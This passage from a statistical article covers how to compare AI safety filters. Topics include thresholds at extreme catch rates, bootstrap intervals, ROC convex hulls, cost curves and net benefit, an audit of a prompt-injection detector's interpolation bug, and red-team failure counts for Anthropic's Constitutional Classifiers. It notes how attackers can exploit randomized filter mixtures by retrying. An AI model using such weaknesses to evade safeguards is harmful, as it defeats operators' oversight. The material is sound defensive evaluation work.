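$$\frac{\text{WSS} - \min}{\max - \min} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

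This is the true negative rate, or one minus the false alarm rate. In the example it is (0.63 + 0.045)/0.90 = 0.75, which is also 1,350/1,800. Normalised work saved at 95% recall is therefore one minus the false alarm rate at a 95% catch rate. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) defines both versions, and *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) reports the true negative rate and cites the equivalence.

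Within one review, the two versions always rank programs the same way. Rankings based on averages over several reviews can differ, because the raw measure gives more weight to reviews with few relevant papers. Kusa compared seven programs on fifteen reviews, and two programs swapped places after the rescaling. This shows that the choice of version can change a ranking, but the two programs' raw averages were too close (0.3351 and 0.3348) to show that either is better.

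Kusa also found that 95% recall is the same as 100% recall for reviews with fewer than 20 relevant papers, because a single miss brings recall below 95%. Researchers often train on half of a review and test on the other half, so the full review needs at least 40 relevant papers. Five of the 23 benchmark reviews that Kusa examined have fewer. For a safety filter, the test set needs at least 100 harmful examples to allow one miss at a 99% catch rate, and 1,000 at 99.9%.

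### Why extreme levels are unstable

Even above those limits, the threshold for a high fixed catch rate depends on very few examples. The higher the rate, the less reliably a threshold found on one sample indicates the filter's true catch rate. If the threshold is the *k*th lowest of *n* independent harmful scores, the true miss rate at that threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. For 1,000 harmful examples, this gives the following results.

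| Fixed catch rate | Misses allowed | Threshold | 95% range of the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 51st lowest score | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 11th lowest score | 0.55% to 1.83% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2nd lowest score | 0.02% to 0.56% |

The top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom at the 95% level and about 23 times the bottom at the 99.9% level. Two filters that both catch 99.9% on the first dataset may therefore have quite different actual catch rates, in which case their false alarms are not being compared at the same catch rate.

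The ROC curve also flattens near the top, so small errors in the catch rate produce large errors in the false alarm rate. Between catch rates of 95% and 99%, filter A raises about 43 more false alarms on average for each additional harmful message it catches. Between 99% and 99.9%, it raises about 1,100 more for each one. For filter B, the figures are 10 and 220.

A single wrong label can then change the result. Suppose A would produce 30,000 false alarms with its threshold at the lowest harmful score, 12,000 at the second lowest and 7,000 at the third lowest. The 99.9% level allows one miss, so the threshold is the second lowest score and the count is 12,000. If the lowest-scoring message turns out to be harmless and the testers replace it with a typical harmful one, the threshold moves up to the old third lowest score and the count drops to 7,000. If the original set had instead contained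 one more harmless message wrongly labeled harmful, with an even lower score, that message would have been the one allowed miss and the count would have been 30,000. At the 95% level, the same mistakes would change A's count of 300 by a few dozen at most.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the Beta distribution for false alarm rates on real data. They divided about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 sets of 10,000, used each set to find a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, and measured the true rate on the remaining photographs. The spread of the 53 results around 10% matched the Beta distribution almost exactly.

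One recommended correction replaces the measured false alarm rate with a higher one that the true rate is unlikely to exceed at any threshold. At 99% confidence, this usually lowered AUROC by one or two percentage points on a benchmark where the best methods often lead by less than one point. But the correction only accounts for sampling error in the benign examples. Safety testers usually have plenty of benign examples and few harmful ones, so most of their uncertainty is about which threshold gives the chosen catch rate.

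Testers can also allow for sampling error when they set the threshold. With 1,000 harmful examples, they can be 95% confident that the true catch rate is at least 99% if they set the threshold at the fifth lowest score instead of the eleventh, but this causes more false alarms. For the same confidence in a 99.9% catch rate, they need about 3,000 examples by the rule of three, even with the threshold at the lowest score. A threshold for a 95% catch rate permits 50 misses in 1,000 examples. For a 99.9% threshold to be as stable, with the same 50 misses, testers would need 50,000 examples.

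### Bootstrapping the threshold as well

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and repeating the analysis on each. For a fixed-level comparison, each repetition has to include the choice of threshold:

1. Draw as many harmful examples as the first dataset contains, with replacement, and use the same draw for both filters.
2. Find each filter's threshold again on this draw.
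3. Draw benign examples from the second dataset in the same way and count each filter's false alarms at its new threshold.
4. Record the ratio of the two counts.

After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios is the interval. If it excludes 1, the filters differ at that level. Using the same draws for both filters keeps the advantage of pairing. If the examples include several versions of one request, each draw should include all of them or none.

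If testers skip step 2, the interval applies only to the two thresholds they used and leaves out the uncertainty about where those thresholds should be. Xiao (2026) held the thresholds fixed in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, an audit of a filter for detecting attacks that spread between AI agents. Xiao resampled twelve attack texts, keeping the six versions of each text together. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter caught 11 of 19 successful attacks, with an interval of 35% to 77%. That interval is a fair measure of how well the filter works at that threshold, but it would be too narrow for comparing the filter with another at a matched catch rate.

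The full bootstrap is also limited because it can only reuse scores that are in the sample. With 1,000 harmful examples and a 99.9% catch rate, the threshold lands on the lowest score in about 26% of the repetitions and on one of the five lowest in 96%. In the example above, the interval for filter A would end at 30,000 false alarms, however low the next harmful message might score. When the lowest score in the sample sets the upper end of the interval, the catch rate is probably too high to estimate from that sample.

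### Tied scores and yes/no filters

Some filters give many messages the same score. A language model that grades messages from 1 to 10 has at most ten useful thresholds, and the catch rate that the testers want may fall between two of them. For example, flagging grades of 4 and above might catch 97.8% of harmful messages with a false alarm rate of 0.8%, while flagging grades of 3 and above catches 99.4% with a false alarm rate of 2.4%, so no threshold gives a catch rate of exactly 99%.

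The simplest solution is to use the threshold that catches 99.4% and set the other filter to catch 99.4% as well. Another is to flag a random three quarters of the messages graded 3, which on average catches 99% of harmful messages with a false alarm rate of 2.0%. This result lies on the straight line between the two operating points. If the operator isn't willing to flag messages at random, the filter can't achieve this result, and a report should not give 2.0% as its false alarm rate at a 99% catch rate.

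Tied scores can also make the actual false alarm rate differ from the intended one. Xiao placed one threshold just above the fourth highest of 192 scores for legitimate replies, to allow up to three false alarms. There were none, so the four highest scores must have been equal. At this threshold the filter caught 1 of the 19 attacks.

A filter that outputs only yes or no has a single operating point, so testers have to adjust the other filter's threshold to match its catch rate. If a yes/no filter catches 99% of harmful messages and raises 1,500 false alarms on the 100,000 benign ones, it does better than A, which raises 2,000 at that catch rate, and worse than B, which raises 1,000. If neither filter has an adjustable threshold, testers can only report both rates for each. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) did this for two teams'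 decisions and seven runs of language models, comparing them on the share of relevant papers each kept and the number of papers left to read. With only these two rates, one filter is clearly better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one.

### An interpolation error in 21 classifiers

Drawing a straight line between operating points caused an error in DonkeyRail, the filter that Xiao audited. DonkeyRail compares an AI agent's reply with the records the agent has read, because heavy copying may mean the agent is passing on a malicious instruction. Its developers published results for 21 classifiers, one for each pairing of three model types with the seven possible combinations of three text-similarity measures.

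You can find the rates at a threshold of 0.5 just by counting the messages that score 0.5 or more. DonkeyRail's code instead looked for 0.5 in the ROC curve's list of thresholds and, if it wasn't there, interpolated between the rates at the two nearest thresholds. This can give the wrong rates, because no score lies between neighbouring thresholds on that list, so the true rates stay constant there and then jump.

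The largest error Xiao reports in detail was in a classifier built on a single yes/no question about one similarity measure, so it gives only two scores. With the threshold at the higher score, it flags 23 of 1,500 benign replies, or 1.5%, and at the lower score it flags all of them. The threshold used, 0.5, fell between the two scores, and interpolation gave a false alarm rate of 50% instead of the correct 1.5%. Counting the flagged replies directly changed the false alarm rate for 19 of the 21 classifiers, and changed either that rate or the catch rate for all 21.

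Most readers would not have suspected a problem from AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The classifier that combines all three similarity measures kept its AUROC of 0.998, and its false alarm rate changed only from 2.2% to 1.9%. But in the published figures, the single-question classifier had 23 times the false alarm rate of the combined one. By direct count, it has six fewer false alarms (23 against 29), though it misses 4 of 1,495 attacks and the combined classifier misses none.

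## Which filter is better when their curves cross?

Filter A is better than filter B at a catch rate of 95% and worse at 99%, so an operator has to know which part of the curves the service will use before choosing. That depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and how common harmful messages are. But sometimes one filter is better whatever those two figures are.

### Dominance

One operating point dominates another if its catch rate is at least as high, its false alarm rate is at least as low, and at least one of the two is better. Filter A at a 95% catch rate dominates B at 95% because it raises half as many false alarms. It also dominates B at 90%, which catches less and has a higher false alarm rate (0.40% against 0.30%). One ROC curve dominates another if its catch rate is at least as high at every false alarm rate and higher at some.

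A filter that dominates another is preferable at any costs and any base rate. The total cost of a filter's errors is the number of misses times the cost of a miss, plus the number of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm. Neither cost is negative, so a filter with fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other can't have a higher total. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* extends this to any measure that never gets worse when the catch rate rises or the false alarm rate falls. On such a measure, a dominated operating point can't score better than the point that dominates it.

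A dominating filter is the better choice only if the two error rates are all that matters. It might be slower, or the few messages it misses might be the most dangerous ones. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, list the assumptions behind this kind of analysis: every miss costs the same, costs add up, and the mix of examples within each class stays as it was in the test. If attackers switch to a disguise that the dominating filter handles badly, it can stop dominating even though the base rate and the costs haven't changed.

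Neither A nor B dominates the other, since their curves cross, but four of the eight operating points in the original table are dominated. A at 95% dominates B at 90% and 95%, and B at 99% and 99.9% dominates A at the same catch rates. The four undominated points, A at 90% and 95% and B at 99% and 99.9%, form the frontier.

### Building the convex hull

Some points on a frontier are still never worth choosing, and the convex hull excludes them. Suppose a third filter catches 96% of harmful messages at a false alarm rate of 0.60%. No point in the table dominates it, because A at 95% catches less and B at 99% raises more false alarms. But however you weigh misses against false alarms, and whatever the base rate, at least one of those two points is better than the third filter.

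The ROC convex hull is the tightest outward-bulging boundary around all the operating points, like a string stretched over the top of them. Provost and Fawcett designed the method for problems such as fraud detection, where the costs and the amount of fraud change from month to month. Developers can discard any operating point below the hull before they know the costs or the amount of fraud. The steps for A and B are as follows.

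1. Plot all eight points on one graph, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, and add the two corners that need no filter at all: flag nothing (0% and 0%) and flag everything (100% and 100%).
2. Start at "flag nothing" and find the point that the steepest line leads to. This is A at 90%, which gains 90 points of catch rate for 0.10 points of false alarms, a slope of 900.
3. From A at 90%, again take the steepest line to a point further right. A at 95% gives a slope of 5/0.20 = 25, while B at 95% and B at 99% each give 10, so the next corner is A at 95%.
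4. From A at 95%, the line to B at 99% has a slope of 4/0.70 = 5.7. The line to A at 99% has a slope of only 2.4, so the hull passes from one filter to the other here.
5. From B at 99%, the steepest line leads to B at 99.9%, with a slope of 0.9/2.0 = 0.45.
6. From B at 99.9%, only "flag everything" improves the catch rate, with a slope of about 0.001.

The third filter lies below the line from A at 95% to B at 99%, which reaches a catch rate of 96.7% at a false alarm rate of 0.60%. A filter's whole curve can lie below the hull. This is true of two of the four classifiers in one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, so no costs or base rate would make either of them the best choice.

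With many filters and thresholds, some points will reach the hull partly by luck. Drummond and Holte therefore warn that a system built from the best points needs testing on fresh data, because its designers already used the old test results to choose its parts.

### Mixing two filters

The hull also includes the lines between its corners, and an operator can reach any point on them by choosing between two filters at random. If a share *w* of the traffic goes to B and the rest goes to A, the combined rates are weighted averages:

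$$R = (1-w)R_A + wR_B \qquad F = (1-w)F_A + wF_B$$

If half the traffic goes to A at a 95% catch rate and half to B at a 99% catch rate, the combined catch rate is (95% + 99%)/2 = 97% and the combined false alarm rate is (0.30% + 1.0%)/2 = 0.65%.

| Way to reach a 97% catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| A alone | 1.15% |
| B alone | 0.80% |
| Half A at 95%, half B at 99% | 0.65% |

The figures for A and B alone are read off a straight line between each filter's points at 95% and 99%. Real ROC curves usually bend above these lines, so each filter alone would probably do somewhat better than the table shows, and the advantage of mixing would be smaller.

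One objection is that two people who send the same message may be treated differently purely by chance. When a flag means a refusal, that is hard to justify to the person refused. Attackers can also exploit the randomness. If the system picks a filter at random each time a message is sent, a message that A misses and B catches gets through half the time, so an attacker who sends it five times has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. A persistent attacker can get through with every message that either filter misses, which is 5% of harmful messages if A also misses everything that B misses, and 6% if their misses don't overlap. Against such attackers, the mixture catches between 94% and 95% of harmful messages, no better than A alone, and raises more than twice as many false alarms as A.

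The operator can make retrying less useful by permanently assigning each account to one filter, but an attacker can then open more accounts, and some users will always have the stricter filter. However, operators rarely need to mix filters. The expected cost of a mixture is the average of the expected costs of its two parts, so it is never lower than the smaller of the two. Provost and Fawcett prove more generally that some corner of the hull always has the lowest expected cost. An operator who wants to minimise expected cost can therefore use one filter at one threshold for everyone.

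Mixing helps when there is a hard limit, such as a maximum false alarm rate or a fixed number of flags that staff can review. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers can handle about 7,460 flags per million messages. A would produce only 3,947 flags at a 95% catch rate and B would produce 10,980 at 99%, while the half-and-half mixture would use the full capacity. An operator who doesn't want to randomise could lower A's threshold until it fills the same capacity, which would give a catch rate of about 95.8% by straight-line interpolation. This would miss about 12 more harmful messages per million messages than the mixture, which may be acceptable in exchange for predictable treatment.

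An operator might beat the hull by running both filters on every message. If both were set to a 95% catch rate and the operator flagged any message that either one flagged, the false alarm rate would be at most 0.90%, which is lower than B's alone at a 99% catch rate. The combination would catch 99.75% of harmful messages if the filters' misses were independent, but only 95% if both missed the same messages. The two ROC curves don't show how much the misses overlap, so testers would have to run both filters on the same examples to find out.

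### Expected cost

To choose between the corners of the hull, the operator needs to put a price on a miss. Take one false alarm as the unit of cost, and say that a miss costs as much as *C* false alarms. With base rate π, catch rate *R* and false alarm rate *F*, the expected cost per message is

$$K = \pi C(1-R) + (1-\pi)F$$

The first term is the chance that a message is harmful and gets through, times the cost of a miss. The second is the chance that a message is benign and the filter flags it. Two operating points cost the same when the misses that one avoids are worth exactly the false alarms that it adds:

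$$\pi C(R_2-R_1) = (1-\pi)(F_2-F_1)$$

Rearranging this gives the slope of the line that joins them on the ROC plot:

$$\frac{R_2-R_1}{F_2-F_1} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi C}$$

All points on a line with this slope have the same expected cost, and that cost is lower on lines closer to the upper left corner. The best operating point is where a line with this slope, sliding down from the upper left, first touches the hull. When harmful messages are rare or misses have a low cost, the line is steep and touches the hull near the left, where there are few false alarms. When misses have a high cost, the line is nearly flat and touches the hull near the top.

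The same result follows from counting errors. If only the eight points in the table are available, these are the four that can be best, with errors per million messages at a base rate of 1 in 1,000:

| Operating point | Misses | False alarms | Added false alarms per miss avoided | Best when a miss is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 90% | 100 | 999 | | fewer than 40 false alarms |
| A at 95% | 50 | 2,997 | 40 | 40 to 175 |
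| B at 99% | 10 | 9,990 | 175 | 175 to 2,220 |
| B at 99.9% | 1 | 29,970 | 2,220 | more than 2,220 |

Moving from A at 95% to B at 99% avoids 40 misses and adds 6,993 false alarms, or about 175 for each miss avoided. If a miss is worth more than that, the move pays. An operator choosing between the two filters therefore only has to decide whether a miss is worth more or less than 175 false alarms, which is a much easier question than what a miss costs exactly. (Flagging nothing would be cheaper still if a miss were worth less than about 1.1 false alarms, and flagging everything would be cheapest above about 970,000.)

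The highest limit is also the least certain. If B had missed three test messages instead of one at its lowest threshold, the limit would be about 2,850 instead of 2,220.

Provost and Fawcett use ranges of costs in the same way. In one example, benign cases are five times as common as harmful ones, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, and a miss costs between $200 and $250. The slope is then between 5 × 10/250 = 0.2 and 5 × 20/200 = 0.5. One classifier is best over that whole range, so better cost estimates would change only its exact threshold, not which classifier to use. For a wider range of slopes, from 0.5 to 3, three different classifiers are each best over part of the range, and the developers would need to know more about the costs before choosing.

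### A change in the base rate

If harmful messages become ten times rarer, lowering the threshold prevents a tenth as many misses but adds almost the same number of false alarms. Each miss avoided then comes with about ten times as many false alarms, so all the limits rise about tenfold.

| Base rate | A at 90% gives way to A at 95% | A at 95% gives way to B at 99% | B at 99% gives way to B at 99.9% |
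|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 17 | 220 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 175 | 2,220 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 1,750 | 22,220 |

Suppose one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the best choice is filter B at a 99% catch rate. At 1 in 10,000, the best choice is filter A at a 95% catch rate, even though the filters, the test results and the harm from each miss are the same. The base rate never changes which filter has fewer false alarms at a given catch rate, but it can change which catch rate is best. When the curves cross, that can change which filter is best.

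Test results therefore need restating at the service's base rate before anyone uses them to choose a threshold. For precision, this takes only the formula from the first section, with the service's base rate in place of the test set's. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a reporting method for a service that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the ocean's surface. Experts check the images that the classifier flags, so a false alarm wastes their time. A missed wave matters less, because the satellite images the same place again and the service later rescans its archive with improved models.

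Earlier versions of the classifier were tested on equal numbers of images with and without waves, but waves appear in only about 5% of the images the service receives. Pinelo and colleagues propose reporting results from a balanced test set, a test set at the service's own base rate and actual use. For the base-rate test, they set aside 1,537 images with waves and 29,203 without, fixed the threshold on other data and ran the new classifier on the set once. It caught 1,271 of the images with waves and raised 100 false alarms.

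| New classifier | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 82.7% | 99.6% |
| Test set with 5% waves | 82.7% | 92.7% |
| Images that experts checked after deployment | 66.9% | 79.4% |

The first two rows describe the same classifier at the same threshold, but the share of flags that are wrong rises from 0.4% to 7.3%. That increase made the classifier miss the team's interim target of 0.90 for the F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate into one number. It scored 0.904 on the balanced set but 0.874 at the realistic base rate.

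The correction matters far more for the older classifier that the new one replaced, because the older one wrongly flagged about a quarter of the images without waves. Its precision on balanced data was 79.4%, which matches the new classifier's result in use only by coincidence. At a base rate of 5%, its precision would be about 17%, close to the 19% found in the experts' checks.

Restating results corrects only for the base rate. The new classifier's precision in use fell well short of 92.7%, and the base rate can't explain the gap. About 19% of the images that experts checked contained waves, and a higher share of waves should have raised the precision. So the error rates must have differed from those in the test.

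The 5% is also only an estimate, because experts mostly check images that the classifier scores as likely to contain waves. With the error rates from the test, precision would be 96% if waves appeared in 10% of images, 83% at 2% and 71% at 1%. For a safety filter, the base rate is probably harder to estimate, since people who send harmful messages try to hide them. Restating the results at several plausible base rates is safer than relying on one.

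Pinelo and colleagues also point out that developers can't fix low precision in use by adjusting the classifier's scores to fit the new base rate, as they sometimes try to do. The adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, so precision at a fixed catch rate can't change. The adjustment can still help an operator decide where to put the threshold.

### Cost curves

On an ROC plot, costs and base rates appear only as slopes, which are hard to judge by eye. Drummond and Holte's cost curves put them on the horizontal axis instead. They combine the two into one number between 0 and 1:

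$$x = \frac{\pi C}{\pi C + (1-\pi)}$$

This is the share of the total possible cost that would come from misses if the filter got every message wrong. When *x* is near 0, false alarms matter most, either because harmful messages are very rare or because misses cost little. When *x* is near 1, misses matter most. The vertical axis is the expected cost as a fraction of that worst case:

$$y = (1-R)x + F(1-x)$$

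Each operating point becomes a straight line from its false alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The line for filter A at a 95% catch rate rises from 0.3% to 5%. The line for filter B at a 99% catch rate is flat at 1%, because its false alarm rate and miss rate are equal. The lines cross at *x* = 0.15, where a miss is as bad as 175 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, or 1,750 at 1 in 10,000.

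With all eight lines on one graph, the lowest line at each value of *x* shows the best operating point. These lowest segments form the lower envelope, which contains the same information as the convex hull. For the two filters, the best operating point is A at 90% when *x* is below 0.04, A at 95% from 0.04 to 0.15, B at 99% from 0.15 to 0.69, and B at 99.9% above 0.69.

The vertical gap between the lines on the graph also shows how much worse the wrong filter would be. The table below gives the same information in false alarms per million messages, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and with each filter set to the best of its four thresholds.

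| A miss is worth | Lowest cost with A | Lowest cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,999 (at 90%) | 4,996 (at 90%) |
| 100 | 7,997 (at 95%) | 10,990 (at 99%) |
| 1,000 | 29,980 (at 99%) | 19,990 (at 99%) |
| 10,000 | 119,980 (at 99%) | 39,970 (at 99.9%) |

The choice between A and B hardly matters near the point where their curves cross, but it matters farther away. If a miss is as harmful as 10,000 false alarms, A's errors do three times as much total harm as B's, and if a miss is only as harmful as 10, B's errors do two and a half times as much as A's.

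Drummond and Holte also draw the lines for flagging nothing and flagging everything, since a filter that costs more than either is useless at that value of *x*. They approximately repeated a published experiment on sonar signals that had compared training methods at cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. At ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, giving every signal the same label would have cost less than using any of the classifiers, which a table of results without these two baselines would not have shown.

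The same graph can show sampling error as confidence bands, but these are easy to misread because two filters' bands can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant. In one of Drummond and Holte's examples, the bands overlap at every value of *x*, yet the difference is significant throughout because the two classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The interval to plot is the paired confidence interval for the difference in cost.

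The statistician David Hand had argued that small differences between classifiers in the laboratory mean little, because conditions in use are unpredictable. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, agreed in general but made an exception for unknown costs and base rates. A cost curve covers every combination of the two, so a filter that does better at all of them is the better choice even when the costs and base rate are unknown. Holte conceded that no similar method existed for changes within a class, which for a safety filter would include new kinds of attack.

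### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually present the same trade-off as a benefit. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge whether a prediction model would help doctors decide whom to treat. In the notation used here, net benefit is

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi R - \frac{(1-\pi)F}{C}$$

Net benefit is the number of harmful messages caught minus the number of false alarms divided by *C*, the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. Suppose 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful and a miss is worth 100 false alarms. In a million messages, A at a 95% catch rate catches 950 harmful messages and raises 2,997 false alarms, which count as 30 catches. Its net benefit is therefore 920 per million, equivalent to catching 920 harmful messages with no false alarms. B at 99% has a lower net benefit, 890. If a miss is worth 1,000 false alarms, B at 99% has the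 higher net benefit, 980 compared with 947 for A at 95%.

Doctors express *C* as a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which they would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, and because nine of the ten biopsies would be unnecessary, the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, the threshold probability is 1/(1 + *C*). The limit of 175 between A and B corresponds to a threshold of about 0.6%, so B is better for an operator who would flag a message with a 1 in 200 chance of being harmful, and A is better for one who would only act at 1 in 100.

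A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold probability, along with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Readers compare the curves over the range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues end that range at 20%, because they think no doctor or patient should demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. If one model has the highest net benefit over the whole range, nobody has to settle on an exact threshold.

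Net benefit and expected cost agree on the winner at any given relative cost of misses and false alarms, because net benefit equals π − *K*/*C*. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, prove the equivalent result for decision curves and Brier curves, a type of cost curve. They also warn against summing either measure over a range of relative costs, which someone might do to get a single score when the curves cross. Decision curves hold the cost of a miss constant and vary the cost of a false alarm, while Brier curves hold the sum of the two constant. Averaging therefore weights the relative costs differently in each method, and neither weighting necessarily suits the problem.

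Standard decision curves also assume that the model's scores are accurate probabilities, so that a doctor who acts at a risk of 10% can set the model's threshold at 0.10. Safety filters' scores often aren't probabilities. Vickers and colleagues show the danger with a model whose predictions have all been divided by ten. This leaves the order of the patients, and so the AUROC, unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second curve that uses the best available threshold for each relative weighting of false alarms and missed cases. The gap between the two curves shows how much the operator could gain just by correcting the scores. The second curve is the right one for comparing filters with arbitrary scores.

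### Pricing a catastrophic miss

All these methods need at least a rough range for *C*, and even that is hard to estimate for the most serious misuse. A missed request for help with a biological weapon will almost always lead to no harm, but very occasionally it might contribute to a disaster. The expected harm from a miss is then the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do, and nobody has good data on either.

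Suppose a disaster would be as bad as 10 billion false alarms, and the chance that a given miss leads to one is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. A miss is then as bad as 1,000 to 100,000 false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, B is better than A across this whole range, and only B's threshold remains to be chosen. Setting B's catch rate too low could do more harm than setting it too high. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the expected harm from running B at 99.9% is about 1.5 times that of running it at 99%. If a miss is as bad as 100,000, the expected harm at 99% is nearly eight times that at 99.9%. An operator who can't narrow the range therefore has good reason to choose the higher catch rate.

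But the base rate of such requests is uncertain too. If only 1 message in 100,000 is harmful, A at 90% is best at the bottom of the same price range, A at 95% in the middle and B at 99% at the top, so the price estimate no longer determines which filter is better.

Drummond and Holte's method assumes that every error does a finite amount of harm, which excludes the view, as some people would say, that no number of false alarms could justify a catastrophic miss. The assumption is reasonable, because if a miss were infinitely bad, the best policy would be to flag every message. Simply adding up the harm from each error is doubtful here, however. Ten misses may not be ten times as bad as one if a single success gives an attacker everything they need, and a service that refuses too many ordinary requests may lose all its users.

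Some developers set explicit weights for the two kinds of error, as Google DeepMind did for its Gemini probes, but operators often choose a minimum catch rate or a maximum refusal rate instead. That choice still implies a weighting. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an operator who keeps B at a 99% catch rate rather than lowering the threshold to reach 99.9% accepts nine more misses per million messages to avoid 19,980 false alarms. This is the right decision only if a miss is less than 2,220 times as bad as a false alarm, and the operator can at least consider whether that figure seems plausible.

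## How do you compare filters on more than two measures?

Operators also care how much a filter costs to run, how many ordinary users it refuses and how well it resists people trying to break it. The definition of dominance stays the same with more measures, but dominance becomes rarer. If four filters were ranked at random on each measure, an average of 2.1 of them would be on the frontier with two measures, 2.9 with three and 3.4 with four. A long list of measures can therefore leave almost every filter on the frontier.

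### Four systems from Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Constitutional Classifiers. The last-generation system uses one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The exchange classifier is a single model that reads the prompt and answer together. The two-stage cascade, the early version described in the first section, puts a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The production system replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activations.

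Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | High-risk failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
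| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

On failures and refusals alone, the two-stage cascade dominates the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, but not the production system, which has fewer failures and more refusals. Adding compute as a third measure still leaves only the cascade and the production system on the frontier, because the cascade also needs less compute than the two systems it dominates.

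The compute savings depend on how much traffic each stage processes. In the two-stage cascade, the smaller classifier processes every exchange and uses about a third as much compute on each as the larger one. The larger one processes about 10% of traffic. Together they use 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger one on everything, and the smaller one accounts for 77% of that. A probe uses almost no extra compute because the protected model has already computed the activations. With a probe as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the cascade uses about 0.055 times as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything, an eighth of the 0.43 figure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the production system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

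The refusal rates are harder to compare. The 0.073% in the table is for a rebuilt version of the old design, while the original system's rate was 0.38%. Anthropic's announcement describes the production system's 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the original system, but the drop from the rebuilt version is 32%. The measurement periods may also differ. Cunningham and colleagues say the refusal rates in their comparison come from the first week on live traffic, but elsewhere they say the 0.05% comes from a month in shadow mode.

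Each system also ran at only one setting. If the production system's threshold were raised until it refused 0.036% of queries, its failures could be compared with the two-stage cascade's at the same refusal rate. That would take another round of human testing.

Adding average search time as a fourth measure would put a third system, the exchange classifier, back on the frontier. Testers took longer on average to find a failure in it than in the two-stage cascade, so neither system would dominate the other. But the exchange classifier's average comes from only two failures.

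### Are the differences in failures real?

The failure rates come from 21 failures in about 1.7 million attempts. Rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* events is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

where λ is the expected number. An exact 95% interval for λ works like the one for misses. For the production system's single failure, the upper limit *U* solves *e*^(−*U*)(1 + *U*) = 0.025, which gives 5.57 failures in 198,000 attempts, or 0.028 per thousand.

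| System | Failures | Attempts | 95% interval per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

All four intervals overlap, but as with cost curves, testing the differences directly is better. The production system and the two-stage cascade had six failures between them, and 26% of the attempts were against the production system. If the two were equally hard to break, the production system would have at most one of the six failures about 51% of the time. Its lower failure rate is therefore no evidence that it is harder to break.

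The evidence that the production system is harder to break than the last-generation system is only slightly stronger. If they were equally hard to break, the production system would have at most one of their 14 failures about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight failures in 993,000 attempts. If all four systems were equally hard to break, the newer three would have eight or fewer of the 21 failures about 4.5% of the time, or roughly 9% on a two-sided test. This is some evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, but there is hardly any evidence for ranking them against one another. To show with 80% power that rates of 0.0088 and 0.0051 failures per thousand attempts differ, testers would need about 7.8 million attempts against each system, roughly 40 times as many as the production system received.

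The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many attempts must have been variations on one idea.

The campaigns differed in the model and the test as well as the filter. The last-generation system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade protected Claude Opus 4, and the production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues say that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 should matter little, because earlier work found that resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifiers. But they also changed the test before the last two campaigns. They replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty to $35,000, reduced the reward for methods that worked on fewer questions, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and stopped counting attempts against the testers' credits.

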